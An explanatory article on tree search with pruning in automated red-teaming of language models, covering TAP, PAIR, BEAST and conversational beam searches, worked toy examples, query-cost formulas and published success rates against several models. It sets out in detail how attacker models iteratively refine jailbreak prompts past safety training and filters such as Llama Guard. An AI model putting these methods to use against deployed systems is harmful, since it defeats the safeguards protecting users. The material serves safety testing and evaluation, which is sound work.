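# Tree search with pruning in automated red-teaming: how branching factor, beam width and depth affect cost, coverage and success

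## What does a tree search over prompts look for, and what are its three settings?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its makers can find its faults before they cause harm. To red-team a large language model, a program that replies to text with text, a tester writes prompts and checks the replies for things the developer meant to prevent, such as insults, leaked phone numbers or instructions for a crime. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early effort at the AI company Anthropic to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs.

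Testers first wrote their prompts by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that human annotators are expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases they write. The paper cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users provoked into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that manual work is also hard to reproduce and to repeat for every new version of a model.

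Perez and colleagues' remedy was to have one language model write the tests for another. One model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive answers. Later work has kept these three roles, though their names vary. The attacker model (also called the red model, challenger or auditor) proposes candidates, each a prompt or a turn in a conversation. The target model is the model under test. The judge is a model or classifier that scores how far a response shows the specific failure sought, which is called the goal. The attacker model usually cannot access the target model's internals and works only from its text responses.

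The choice of model for each role affects the result. An attacker model that refuses to write prompts makes the target model look safer than it is, so Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used attacker models without safety restrictions. Franco also split the judge's work between a fast scorer, which guided the attack while it ran, and a panel of five other models, which reviewed each apparent success afterwards and had to confirm it by at least four votes.

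### Why a fixed list of prompts falls short

A tester can use these three roles without any search, by sending a fixed list of prompts and collecting the judge's scores. Fixed lists make models easy to compare and work well for tracking known risks. But Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) observe in *CART* that such a test doesn't use one result to choose the next prompt. A prompt may target the right weakness and still fail to expose it because the wording or context is wrong. Behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and strategic deception also often surface only several turns into a conversation, as Jao and Lampinen (2026) note in *Value Probes*.

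Zhang and colleagues compared replaying a set of prompts unchanged with a procedure that adapts those prompts to earlier results. The adaptive procedure found more failures in every target model that had a baseline for comparison. Zhang and colleagues note that its counts do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because it deliberately concentrates on areas that have already produced failures.

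In Franco's figures for two recent Anthropic models, six static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, were applied to 7,826 harmful goals and produced confirmed failures in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An adaptive tree search succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the same goals. The static rates count each goal six times and the tree search rates count it once, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 had been on different goals, the disguises would have succeeded on about 1% of goals. For defences added on top of a model, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports a larger gap, with attack success rates near zero in static tests and above 90% in adaptive ones.

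Feedback explains only part of this. Against a third model, Fable 5.1, Franco found that a single persuasive rewording of each request, with no feedback from the target model, succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% for tree search. So a fixed list falls short partly because it lacks fresh wording for each goal, and how much feedback adds beyond that depends on the target model.

### Beam search, from speech to prompts

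An attacker model that adapts after a refusal could write many different next prompts, and many more after each of those. Speech recognition systems had the same problem in the 1970s, when they had to find which of an enormous number of possible sentences best fitted a stretch of sound.

*Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes how Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University dealt with it. In 1971 a group of scientists had called for a system that could, within five years, understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. One early attempt, DRAGON, followed every path through a network of permitted pronunciations in parallel, so it found the best match for the whole utterance. It was accurate for its time but ran five to ten times slower than the group's previous system. Its successor, HARPY (described in Lowerre's 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*),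 kept only the best path and a "beam" of paths that scored nearly as well at each decision point. It dropped the rest and never went back to them. HARPY recognised speech over a vocabulary of 1,011 words with a semantic error of 5%, where the specification had allowed 10%. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, it won the challenge set by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

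The method is now called beam search. In each round, the program expands every surviving node of the tree into several new ones, scores them, and keeps the best few. The number kept is usually fixed in advance. Greedy search is the special case that keeps only the best node, while exhaustive breadth-first search keeps them all, so its tree grows exponentially.

Beam search saves computation but loses DRAGON's guarantee of finding the best path, because a node discarded for its poor score may have had the best descendant. A search over prompts would lack that guarantee even if it discarded nothing. DRAGON's network was finite, but an attacker model can always write another prompt, so the search would cover only the prompts the model happened to propose.

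*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (Taneja, 2025) applied beam search to harmless prompts, which makes the parts of the search easy to see. The root of the tree was an ordinary instruction for a task such as classifying a sentence's sentiment. A language model rewrote the instruction in four set ways, such as shortening it or adding examples, and the program scored each version by its accuracy on a few practice questions. It kept the best two and expanded them once more. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.80 on the practice questions, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 on fresh ones. These numbers are rough, because each task had only five practice questions and ten fresh ones. But a gap between practice and fresh results is typical of the method, because a search improves whatever its score measures, including the score's quirks. In red-teaming, that score comes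 from the judge.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied beam search to language model reasoning. Each node is a partly solved problem, and the model both proposes the next steps and rates them. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games when it wrote out its reasoning in one pass. About 60% of those passes had already gone wrong at the first step. With tree search, GPT-4 solved 45% when the program kept one partial solution per step and 74% when it kept five.

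Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) brought this kind of branching and pruning to red-teaming in *Tree of Attacks*. They noted that the task differs from those in Tree of Thoughts because a prompt that makes a model fail does not break down into intermediate steps as an arithmetic problem does. Each node in their tree is a complete prompt that the target model can answer, so the search may succeed in any round.

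### Branching factor, beam width and depth

The search has three settings. The branching factor, b, is the number of new candidates the attacker model generates from each surviving node in a round. The beam width, w, is the maximum number of nodes the search keeps after a round. The depth, d, is the maximum number of rounds. In some methods, each round refines a single prompt again, and in others it adds a turn to a conversation. Top-w pruning keeps the w highest-scoring nodes and discards the rest, so the search never explores their descendants.

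A small example tree has branching factor b = 2, beam width w = 2 and depth d = 3. The target model is a recipe assistant told to give every quantity in grams, and the goal is to get a recipe in cups. The judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, where 10 means the assistant gave the recipe in cups.

In round one, the attacker model writes two versions of a request for pancakes, A and B. Neither works. A scores 4 and B scores 3, and the search keeps both because it can keep two prompts per round. In round two, A and B get two children each. A1 scores 6, A2 scores 2, B1 scores 5 and B2 scores 1, so the search keeps A1 and B1 and drops the other two. In round three, A1 and B1 get two children each. A1's children score 6 and 7, while one of B1's gets the target model to give a recipe in cups and scores 10. The search reaches its goal after sending the target model two, four and four prompts, ten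 in all.

With w = 1, the search would have dropped B after round one, losing the branch that led to the success. Without pruning, round three would have had eight candidates instead of four. The extra four, the children of A2 and B2, might have included another success, but we can't tell from the pruned search because the attacker model never wrote them.

The letters b, w and d follow Mehrotra and colleagues. Other papers use different letters, or the same letter for a different setting. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains Tree of Thoughts using b for the number of candidates generated, while the original paper uses it for the number kept.

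| Work | New candidates per node | Nodes kept per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | b | w | d |
| Yao and colleagues | k | b | T |
| Jao and Lampinen | k | b | T |
| Taneja | no letter of its own (four set rewritings) | k | d |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | b | no letter | no letter |

The branching factor and the beam width are easy to confuse because papers can use the same letter for either. Mehrotra and colleagues and Jao and Lampinen both ran their main experiments with "b = 4". In Mehrotra and colleagues' attacks, this means that each node produces four new candidates and up to ten nodes are kept. In Jao and Lampinen's conversations, it means that four nodes are kept and each produces two new candidates. From here on, b means the branching factor, w the beam width and d the depth, whatever letters the original paper used.

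### Success rate, queries and coverage

The success rate of a search is the share of goals for which it finds at least one response that the judge classifies as a failure of the target model. A query is one call to the target model. Calls to the attacker model and the judge also take time and money, and need to be counted separately. Coverage is the number of distinct kinds of failure a search finds.

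Published success rates use different denominators. Mehrotra and colleagues divide by goals, Franco by attempts, and Perez and colleagues by test questions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that measure different things.

Even with one definition of success throughout, a success rate doesn't measure coverage or the number of queries used. A success on the third query counts the same as one on the hundredth, so two searches with the same success rate can use very different numbers of queries. The method of Mehrotra and colleagues stops at the first success for each goal, which saves queries but finds at most one failure per goal. Continuing the search might reveal a quite different failure for the same goal, which would increase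 coverage and the number of queries but not the success rate.

Success can rise while coverage falls, as it did in the first experiments of Perez and colleagues. They sampled half a million varied questions from an attacker model with no special training, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive replies. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew such replies. In the most successful version, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model kept returning to one successful line of questioning, about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

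Whether that matters depends on the tester's goal. It answers, with little effort, whether a chatbot can be provoked at all, but a tester who has to repair the chatbot has learned mostly about one weakness. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) likens the repairer's position to looking for a vaguely described needle "in a haystack full of different needles". Its method adds a reward for variety when training the attacker model, because attacker models in earlier work had ended up repeating a few prompts. A tree search that keeps only its highest-scoring nodes has no such reward unless its designer adds one.

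## How does one round of branching and pruning work?

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method from Mehrotra and colleagues, removes candidates at two points in each round. Before the candidates reach the target model, a relevance filter deletes those that no longer pursue the goal. After a judge scores the target's responses, top-w pruning keeps only the w highest-scoring candidates. One language model, the evaluator, acts as both relevance filter and judge, with separate instructions for each job. In the main experiments, the evaluator was GPT-4 and the attacker model was Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

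The search starts from a root that holds the goal and an empty history. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The attacker model reads the history of each surviving node and writes b new candidates from it. Before each candidate, it writes a short assessment of how the prompt should change.
2. The evaluator compares each candidate with the goal, and the program deletes any that ask for something else.
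3. The program sends every remaining candidate to the target model, each as the opening of a new conversation.
4. The evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. If a response scores 10, the search returns that candidate and stops.
5. If no response scores 10, the program adds each attempt to its node's history, keeps the w nodes with the highest scores and deletes the rest. It breaks ties arbitrarily.

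If d rounds pass without a 10, the search returns nothing.

Scores from 1 to 9 all count as failures, and the search uses them only to rank the nodes. If the judge's scores were only pass or fail, all failed nodes would tie, and the choice of which w to keep would be arbitrary.

Top-w pruning has no effect until more than w candidates pass the relevance filter. With Mehrotra and colleagues' settings of b = 4 and w = 10, the root has at most four children, so every child that passes the filter survives round one regardless of its score. Round two can produce up to 16 candidates, so it is the first round in which a low score can end a branch.

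The relevance filter compares each candidate with the original goal, not with its parent, so a line of candidates can't drift away from the goal through a series of small changes unless the filter makes a mistake. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the attacker model's prompts in PAIR, the older method that TAP extends, had drifted off the goal. Without a filter, such prompts would waste queries. If more than w of them appeared in one round, they could also push every relevant candidate out of the beam.

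Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, write the round as a rule for turning one set of prompts into the next. In slightly simplified notation, let Sₜ be the set of prompts that survive round t, and let r(p) be the score of the response to prompt p. Then:

- Cₜ₊₁ = all the candidates that the attacker model writes from the prompts in Sₜ, b from each
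- Vₜ₊₁ = the candidates in Cₜ₊₁ that pass the relevance filter
- Sₜ₊₁ = the w candidates in Vₜ₊₁ with the highest r (or all of them, if there are fewer than w)

Sₜ₊₁ contains only new candidates, because TAP does not rank parents against their children. A prompt that scored 8 is therefore replaced by its children even if they all score 3, and the best score in the beam can fall from one round to the next. *BeamAttack* (2023), a method that misleads a language model by replacing words in a text, ranks the previous round's best texts alongside the new ones, so a good text stays until something better displaces it. TAP still keeps the parent's prompt, response and score in its children's histories, so the attacker model can return to the earlier wording. That record is lost if the search prunes all the children.

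### What each node stores

A node stores one candidate and the history of attempts on the path from the root to that node, including each attempt's prompt, response and score. It stores nothing about other branches. Only the attacker model reads this history. The target model receives a single prompt, with no record of earlier attempts.

Mehrotra and colleagues kept the histories separate so that different branches could follow different approaches while pruning still moved effort towards the better ones. The b candidates from one node share a history, so they differ only through the randomness in the attacker model's sampling. Candidates from different nodes also differ because their histories contain different attempts, and a language model's output depends heavily on the text that precedes it.

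By deleting off-goal prompts, the relevance filter saves queries and keeps those prompts out of the history, where they could lead the attacker model to write more of them. Mehrotra and colleagues observed that the next prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off-goal after an off-goal prompt than after one that had kept to the goal.

The drawback is that no information passes between branches. If the target model ignores a certain kind of request in one branch, another branch may use a round to test the same thing. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025), which searches over conversations, instead collects partial successes from all branches and gives them to the attacker model in whichever branch it writes next. The attacker can then use a discovery from one branch in any other right away, but the shared text probably makes the branches more alike.

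### PAIR, a search with a single branch

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which refines one prompt at a time. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something that its safety training should prevent. In PAIR, the attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target model responds, and the judge decides whether the response is the kind of failure sought. If it isn't, the program gives the candidate, the response and the verdict to the attacker model, which writes a new candidate. The loop ends at the first success or after a fixed number of attempts.

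The attacker model works in a chat format and can read all its earlier attempts, while the target model sees each candidate without any history. The attacker model must also explain how each candidate improves on the previous ones. Chao and colleagues included this step because language models tend to produce better output when they reason in writing before answering, and TAP kept it.

PAIR needs only a yes or no from its judge, because it never ranks candidates against each other. An incorrect yes ends the loop with a prompt that doesn't work. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 pairs of prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88% of cases, but it flagged 16% of the responses that the experts had not counted as jailbreaks. The team chose Llama Guard, an open classifier for unsafe content, which wrongly flagged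 only 7%. However, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, and after each miss the loop keeps refining a prompt that has already worked.

TAP becomes PAIR when b = 1 and both kinds of pruning are off. The tree is then a single chain with one node per round. Top-w pruning removes nothing from a chain at any beam width, so when b = 1, the relevance filter is the only pruning step that can have an effect.

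Chao and colleagues' standard setting was 30 parallel chains of at most three attempts each, which they chose after finding that many short chains worked better than a few long ones. The chains exchange no information, and the program never drops one for scoring badly. Mehrotra and colleagues noticed that all the chains start from an empty history and that many of the first prompts followed nearly identical strategies. TAP avoids some of this repetition because it asks for only b candidates from any one history.

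Software implementations can differ from the published methods. The documentation of garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, describes its PAIR test as TAP run with PAIR's settings, but the defaults it lists include a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and pruning switched on. Anyone comparing the two methods in garak should therefore check which values it used. Azure's *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)*, a guide to the version in Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit, describes a search that opens with w branches instead of the b branches used by Mehrotra and colleagues. With b = 4 and w = 10, the search starts with ten prompts instead of four.

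### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the target model is a maths tutor and the goal is to get it to state that 17 × 6 = 112, when the correct answer is 102. The judge gives 1 for a plain correction and 10 for full agreement, and the settings are b = 3 and w = 2. All the scores are invented.

| Round | Candidate | What it asks the tutor to do | Relevance filter | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
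| 1 | A | Confirm a pupil's answer of 112 | passes | 4 | kept |
| 1 | B | Confirm a bill of £112 for 17 tickets at £6 each | passes | 6 | kept |
| 1 | C | Mark three sums, one of which is 17 × 6 = 112 | passes | 2 | deleted |
| 2 | A1 | Confirm 112, which is also in the textbook's answer key | passes | 3 | deleted |
| 2 | A2 | Work out 17 × 6 | fails | none | deleted |
| 2 | A3 | Mark the pupil's answer of 112 right or wrong | passes | 7 | kept |
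| 2 | B1 | Confirm the bill, given that there was no booking fee | passes | 2 | deleted |
| 2 | B2 | Say whether a £10 booking fee would explain the bill | fails | none | deleted |
| 2 | B3 | Confirm the bill, which the cashier has already checked | passes | 6 | kept |

In round one, the attacker model writes A, B and C from the empty history at the root. All three ask the tutor to accept the false sum, so they pass the relevance filter and go to the target model. In A, the tutor praises the pupil's method but gives the answer as 102. In B, it tells the customer that the bill looks fine, then adds that the tickets alone come to £102 and the rest may be a fee. In C, it marks the false sum wrong and corrects it. No response scores 10, and the search can keep only two of the three nodes, so it deletes C.

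In round two, the attacker model writes three candidates after reading A's history and three more after reading B's. The relevance filter removes two of the six, A2 and B2. A2 is an ordinary question that makes no false claim. B2 fails because the bill would be correct with a £10 fee, so a tutor that said yes would have made no mistake. B2 is harder to catch than A2 because it follows naturally from the tutor's remark about a fee and still mentions £112. The target model answers the other four, and the search keeps A3 and B3. So far, the attacker model has written nine candidates and the target model has answered seven.

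A3's history now contains two attempts, A and A3. It doesn't include A1, the sibling that mentioned the answer key and scored only 3, so the attacker model might try the answer key again from A3 in round three.

Deleting C may have been a mistake. A tutor that checks three sums carefully might skim a list of forty, and a later version of C could have used a longer list. The score of 2 measured the tutor's response to the short list, which is weak evidence of how it would handle a long one. With w = 3, the search would have kept C and tried three refinements of it in round two. Jao and Lampinen rank nodes by the predicted scores of their descendants, so they don't rely on the current score alone.

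### What else can a node be?

Beam search can work with anything that a program can extend and score. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) extend a string of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. In *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, Liu and Xiao (2025) build up combinations of strategies. Jao and Lampinen extend a conversation. In each case, b and d count something different.

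| Work | A node is | Each child adds | Depth counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | a complete prompt | a new version of the prompt | versions |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | a string of tokens at the end of a prompt | one token | tokens |
| Liu and Xiao | a set of strategies | one strategy | strategies in the set |
| Jao and Lampinen | a conversation up to a given turn | a user turn and the reply | turns |

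#### Token sequences

BEAST, a method from Sadasivan and colleagues, leaves the tester's request unchanged and adds tokens after it. The program starts with w different first tokens. In each round, it tries b possible next tokens after each string in the beam, sampling them from the target model's own predictions so that the text stays readable. It then scores the b × w longer strings and keeps the best w, without a relevance filter.

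No judge reads a response during this search. The tester chooses a sentence with which the target model should begin its reply, such as "Yes, 17 × 6 is 112", and the program calculates how likely the target model is to produce it. If the wanted sentence has m tokens t₁ to tₘ, the score of a prompt x is:

exp( −(1/m) × Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the target model assigns to each token of the sentence, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The formula gives the sentence's perplexity, and a lower value is better. The perplexity would be 4 if the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, and 1 if it were certain of every token. Calculating it requires the target model's token probabilities, which TAP doesn't need.

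BEAST can search a much wider tree than TAP because it can score a string without waiting for a full response. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) used BEAST with a beam width of 128 and a branching factor of 32, which gives 4,096 candidates per round, compared with at most 40 in TAP with its standard settings. The goal was to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, as a clue to what the feature represents, rather than to attack the model.

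In BEAST, depth d is the number of tokens the search adds. The search can't go back and change an early token, although it can drop the whole string that contains it. A TAP prompt, by contrast, can change completely in any round. Cardoso and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical feature that responds only to the word "foo", measured at the last token. A search that can only add tokens at the end would settle on "foo foo foo", when it might do better to improve the words before a single "foo". Their method therefore also inserts tokens in the middle. It also runs several beams, and for most of the search a text competes only with others in its group, so that minor variations of one text don't take every place.

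#### Combinations of strategies

Liu and Xiao start from a library of strategies that an earlier system built from its own attempts. Each strategy is a general approach to wording a request. The program first retrieves a pool of the K strategies that seem most relevant to the target model's last response, and tries the top w individually. In each later round, it adds one unused strategy from the pool to every surviving combination, has the attacker model write a prompt for each new combination, and keeps the w combinations whose prompts score highest. The search ends when the combinations reach a maximum size.

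The branching factor therefore depends on how many strategies a node has not yet used, rather than being set separately, and it shrinks as the search goes on. With a pool of five strategies and w = 2, the first round tries two single strategies. Each can combine with any of the other four, so round two has eight candidates. The two surviving pairs can each take one of the three remaining strategies, so round three has six. A node's candidates always differ in at least one strategy, whereas TAP relies on chance to make them different. Candidates from different nodes can still overlap. If strategies 1 and 2 both survive round one, adding 2 to 1 gives the same pair as adding 1 to 2, and the procedure as Liu and Xiao describe it tests that pair twice with different prompts.

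The size of the pool limits depth here, because no combination can contain more strategies than the pool. It also limits the number of combinations. Five strategies give only 25 combinations of up to three, so a tester could try them all. That would not cover every prompt, since the attacker model can word each combination in many ways. A combination may therefore score poorly only because its prompt was poorly worded.

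Each step of a larger loop runs one full beam search. The best prompt and the response to it then go back to the attacker model, the program retrieves a new pool of strategies, and another beam search begins. The total number of rounds therefore depends on two settings, the maximum size of a combination and the number of times the loop runs. In Liu and Xiao's description, the best prompt can come from any round, but their pseudocode chooses it only from the final beam, so it would lose a single strategy that did better than every larger combination.

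#### Conversations

In Jao and Lampinen's search, a node is a conversation up to a given turn. For each surviving conversation, the attacker model proposes several next user turns, the target model replies to each, and the program ranks the resulting longer conversations. The target model sees the whole history, so a refusal may influence every later reply, and the search can avoid this only by dropping that branch. In TAP, a refusal has no effect on the target model's next response because the next prompt opens a new conversation.

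Many conversational audits make that choice without a beam. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, the attacker model follows one conversation and decides when to go back and try a different turn. Jao and Lampinen's beam search makes this decision instead, so the attacker model only has to propose turns. Their search runs to its 12-turn limit even after a success, and reports the highest score that any turn reached.

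A depth of eight therefore means different things in the two methods. In TAP, a success in round eight is a single prompt that works without the seven attempts before it. In a conversation, the message that succeeds at turn eight follows seven earlier exchanges and might fail if sent alone. Each node in the conversation also includes the target model's replies, which can vary between runs, so repeating the same user turns may lead to a different conversation.

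In a conversation, the score can also cover either the latest turn or every turn so far. TAP ranks a node by its latest response, while Zhou and Arel add up the judge's scores over all the turns so far. Under their rule, a conversation with scores of 3, 3 and 3 ranks above one with scores of 0, 0 and 8, even though the second has just come much closer to a failure. Adding up the scores favours steady progress and reduces the effect of one unusual reply, but it can also keep a conversation in the search because its early turns scored well.

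A tree of conversations can also be used to train the attacker model. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes DialTree, a system that samples several next turns from each active conversation, prunes the weaker ones at every turn, and trains the attacker on the surviving paths by reinforcement learning. Because several turns start from the same point in a conversation, DialTree can compare them directly during training, which isn't possible with separate, unbranched conversations.

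## What does a setting cost, and how should a fixed budget be split?

The cost of a search depends on how many parent nodes it expands in each round. It starts with one, the root. If every candidate survives, the number of parents multiplies by b every round until it reaches the beam width, w, and then stays there. Counting rounds from i = 0, round i has at most min(bⁱ, w) parents, meaning the smaller of the two numbers, and each parent costs up to b queries. The most queries that a search of d rounds can send is:

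Q = Σ b × min(bⁱ, w), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

With TAP's main settings of b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, the search sends at most 4 queries in round one and 16 in round two. It keeps at most 10 of those 16 candidates, so each of the remaining eight rounds sends at most 40 queries. The maximum total is 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries.

A quicker estimate, b × w × d, gives 400 here, which is too high because it counts a full beam from the first round. Without top-w pruning, the tree would quadruple in width each round, and ten rounds would take 1,398,100 queries.

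Mehrotra and colleagues write the sum with i running from 0 to d, which adds an eleventh round and gives 380. Their pseudocode also allows the extra round if the root counts as depth 0. But they define d in the text as the maximum number of iterations, which gives ten rounds and a total of 340.

Once the beam is full, each further round uses b × w queries, so doubling any one setting roughly doubles the maximum number of queries. Starting from TAP's settings, doubling the depth raises the maximum to 740, doubling the branching factor raises it to 712, and doubling the beam width raises it to 644. Width adds the least because a wider beam takes longer to fill. In a very short search, it may add nothing. With b = 4 and d = 2, for example, the maximum is 20 queries at any width of four or more.

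### What published searches allow

*ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger search than TAP, with b = 5, w = 10 and up to 20 rounds. Its program edits the wording of a prompt without an attacker model, so writing new candidates takes almost no compute. The paper gives a ceiling of 1,000 queries per goal, which is b × w × d. But the algorithm starts from a single prompt, so the exact maximum is 930, plus one query for the original request.

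The 96 target model calls that Jao and Lampinen give for each audit are also the product of branching factor, beam width and depth (2 × 4 × 12). This count is exact if the search starts with four conversations. A tree grown from one conversation would need 86 calls (2 + 4 + 10 × 8).

Dreadnode, which makes red-teaming software, limits the number of trials instead of the depth. An example in its documentation sets b = 5, w = 10 and a maximum of 200 trials. If a trial is one candidate and the tree has a single root, five full rounds use 180 trials and the search stops partway through the sixth. A smaller example in the same guide uses the default settings, b = 3 and w = 10, with a maximum of 30 trials. On the same assumptions, that search stops during the third round. The beam width has no effect because neither of the first two rounds produces more than nine candidates.

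Microsoft's PyRIT has much smaller defaults (b = 2, w = 3, d = 5). It starts with w branches, so its first round sends three prompts and each later round sends six.

| Search | b | w | d | Most queries per goal | How the total arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 4 | 10 | 10 | 340 | 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 |
| Jao and Lampinen | 2 | 4 | 12 | 96 | 12 × 8, with four conversations from the start |
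| Wu and colleagues | 5 | 10 | 20 | 931 | 1 + 5 + 25 + 18 × 50 |
| Dreadnode, larger example | 5 | 10 | not set | 200 | limit on trials |
| PyRIT, defaults | 2 | 3 | 5 | 27 | 3 + 4 × 6 |

The largest of these searches can send more than 30 times as many queries as the smallest, so two "tree search" results may come from very different query budgets.

### Calls that the query count leaves out

TAP calls the attacker model and the relevance filter once each for every candidate, then calls the target model and the judge once each if the candidate passes the filter. If a share q of the candidates passes, the search makes 2 + 2/q calls per query to the target, which is four calls when all candidates pass, six when half do and eight when a third do. A full TAP search in which the filter deletes nothing makes 1,360 calls, of which 340 go to the target model.

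The attacker model may need more than one call per candidate, because it sometimes writes output that the program can't use. By default, garak limits attack attempts to five, probably for this reason.

Calls also differ in price because providers usually charge by the token. Mehrotra and colleagues put the cost of TAP at under $3 per goal for the commercial target models they list, with GPT-4 as the evaluator and target responses of 150 tokens. That figure is based on 2023 and 2024 prices, and longer responses would raise it.

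Calls to the attacker model get longer with depth, because a branch's history grows by one attempt per round. The model processes 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 attempts' worth of history over a ten-round path and 190 over a twenty-round path, so doubling the depth more than quadruples this part of the cost. Dreadnode limits the growth by including only the previous five trials by default.

In a conversation, the target model rereads the earlier turns with each new query, so counting tokens is fairer than counting queries. Jao and Lampinen counted tokens when they compared their beam search with Petri. They stopped each Petri audit once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They matched the attacker model's and the target model's tokens separately and used the later of the two cut-off points, which favoured Petri. Neither count includes the judge, which added 288 calls per audit in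 one version of their search.

A small judge can take much less time to run. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to score responses, and their search took about 82 seconds per goal on one of their target models. When they replaced the judge with random scores, the search took 74 seconds, so the judge seems to have accounted for only about a tenth of the time.

### Why most searches stay below the maximum

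Across nine target models from 2023 and 2024, TAP averaged between 12 and 116 queries per goal, depending on the model, against a maximum of 340. The averages are below the maximum partly because TAP stops at the first success and partly because of its relevance filter. For some target models, the filter accounts for more of the difference than early stopping does.

The filter's effect is clearest on Llama-2-7B, a small open model. TAP succeeded on only 4% of 50 goals, so almost every search should have run all ten rounds. Yet the average was 66 queries, and even if the two successes had used none, the failed searches would have averaged only 69. Early stopping can't explain so low an average, but a filter that passed one candidate in three could, because the tree would then grow by a factor of 4/3 per round instead of 4. Ten rounds would send about 63 queries on average, and the number passing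 in a single round would not exceed ten until round nine. That pass rate is a guess, but it fits the high share of off-goal prompts that Mehrotra and colleagues saw in PAIR. When they ran TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with the filter off, the average rose from 22.5 queries to 55.4.

Early stopping saves few queries when successes come late. The search by Wu and colleagues used an average of 877 of a possible 931 queries per goal. One likely reason is that each edit changes a prompt only slightly, so a search needs many rounds to get far from the original wording.

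#### Averages that leave out the failures

An average taken only over successful searches leaves out the queries used in failed ones, which can be most of the total. Suppose half the goals succeed after 20 queries each, while the other half use all 340 without success. The average over successes is 20, but a tester starting on a new set of goals should expect to use 180 queries per goal. If the developer then fixes the target model so that only the easiest goals still succeed, after 5 queries each, the average over successes falls to 5 even though the search now uses more queries per goal.

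Mehrotra and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind when their averages for PAIR were higher than those its designers published. They believed the designers had counted only successful searches, whereas their own averages include the failures.

Methods are easier to compare by queries per success, which is the average number of queries over all goals divided by the success rate. Against Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, TAP used 116 queries per goal and succeeded on 60% of the goals, while PAIR used 55 and succeeded on 24%. TAP therefore used about twice as many queries per goal but fewer per success, about 194 to PAIR's 229.

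The query count can also show a defence's effect when the success rate does not. When Mehrotra and colleagues placed Llama Guard after GPT-4o to replace unsafe responses with a refusal, TAP's success rate went from 94% to 96%, but its average number of queries rose from 16 to 50. With a smaller query budget, the search might have failed in many of the cases where it succeeded.

All these averages depend on the judge, because a false positive ends a search early. Mehrotra and colleagues found a false positive rate of 13% for GPT-4 as the judge, so finding a genuine failure probably takes somewhat more queries than they report.

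### Waiting time

A round can't begin until the program has scored and pruned the previous round's candidates. Candidates in the same round don't depend on each other, so the program can process them in parallel. The minimum running time therefore grows with depth, while a larger branching factor or beam width adds parallelizable work within each round.

The time saved by a shallow search depends on how many calls can run at once. Suppose that writing, filtering, answering and scoring one candidate takes 20 seconds in all. A full TAP search of 340 candidates over ten rounds would take nearly two hours if candidates ran one at a time, or 200 seconds if every candidate in a round ran at once. PyRIT processes up to ten nodes at a time by default. At that limit, the search would need one batch for the first round of 4 candidates, two for the second round of 16, and four for each of the eight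 rounds of 40. Those 35 batches would take just under 12 minutes. A single round of 340 independent candidates would take 20 seconds with no limit and a little over 11 minutes in batches of ten.

Providers also limit how many calls a customer can make per minute. Dreadnode's software retries blocked calls after increasingly long waits, for up to five minutes in its example. Under these limits, a wide search may run no faster than a deep one.

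Early stopping saves fewer queries when candidates run in parallel. If the fifth of 40 candidates succeeds, a program that sends them one at a time can skip the remaining 35, but a parallel program has already sent them. TAP's pseudocode checks each response as it arrives, while the algorithm of Wu and colleagues completes the round before checking whether to stop.

Depth matters less to a tester with many goals, because searches for different goals can run at the same time. Each result still takes just as long to arrive, but the computers don't sit idle between rounds.

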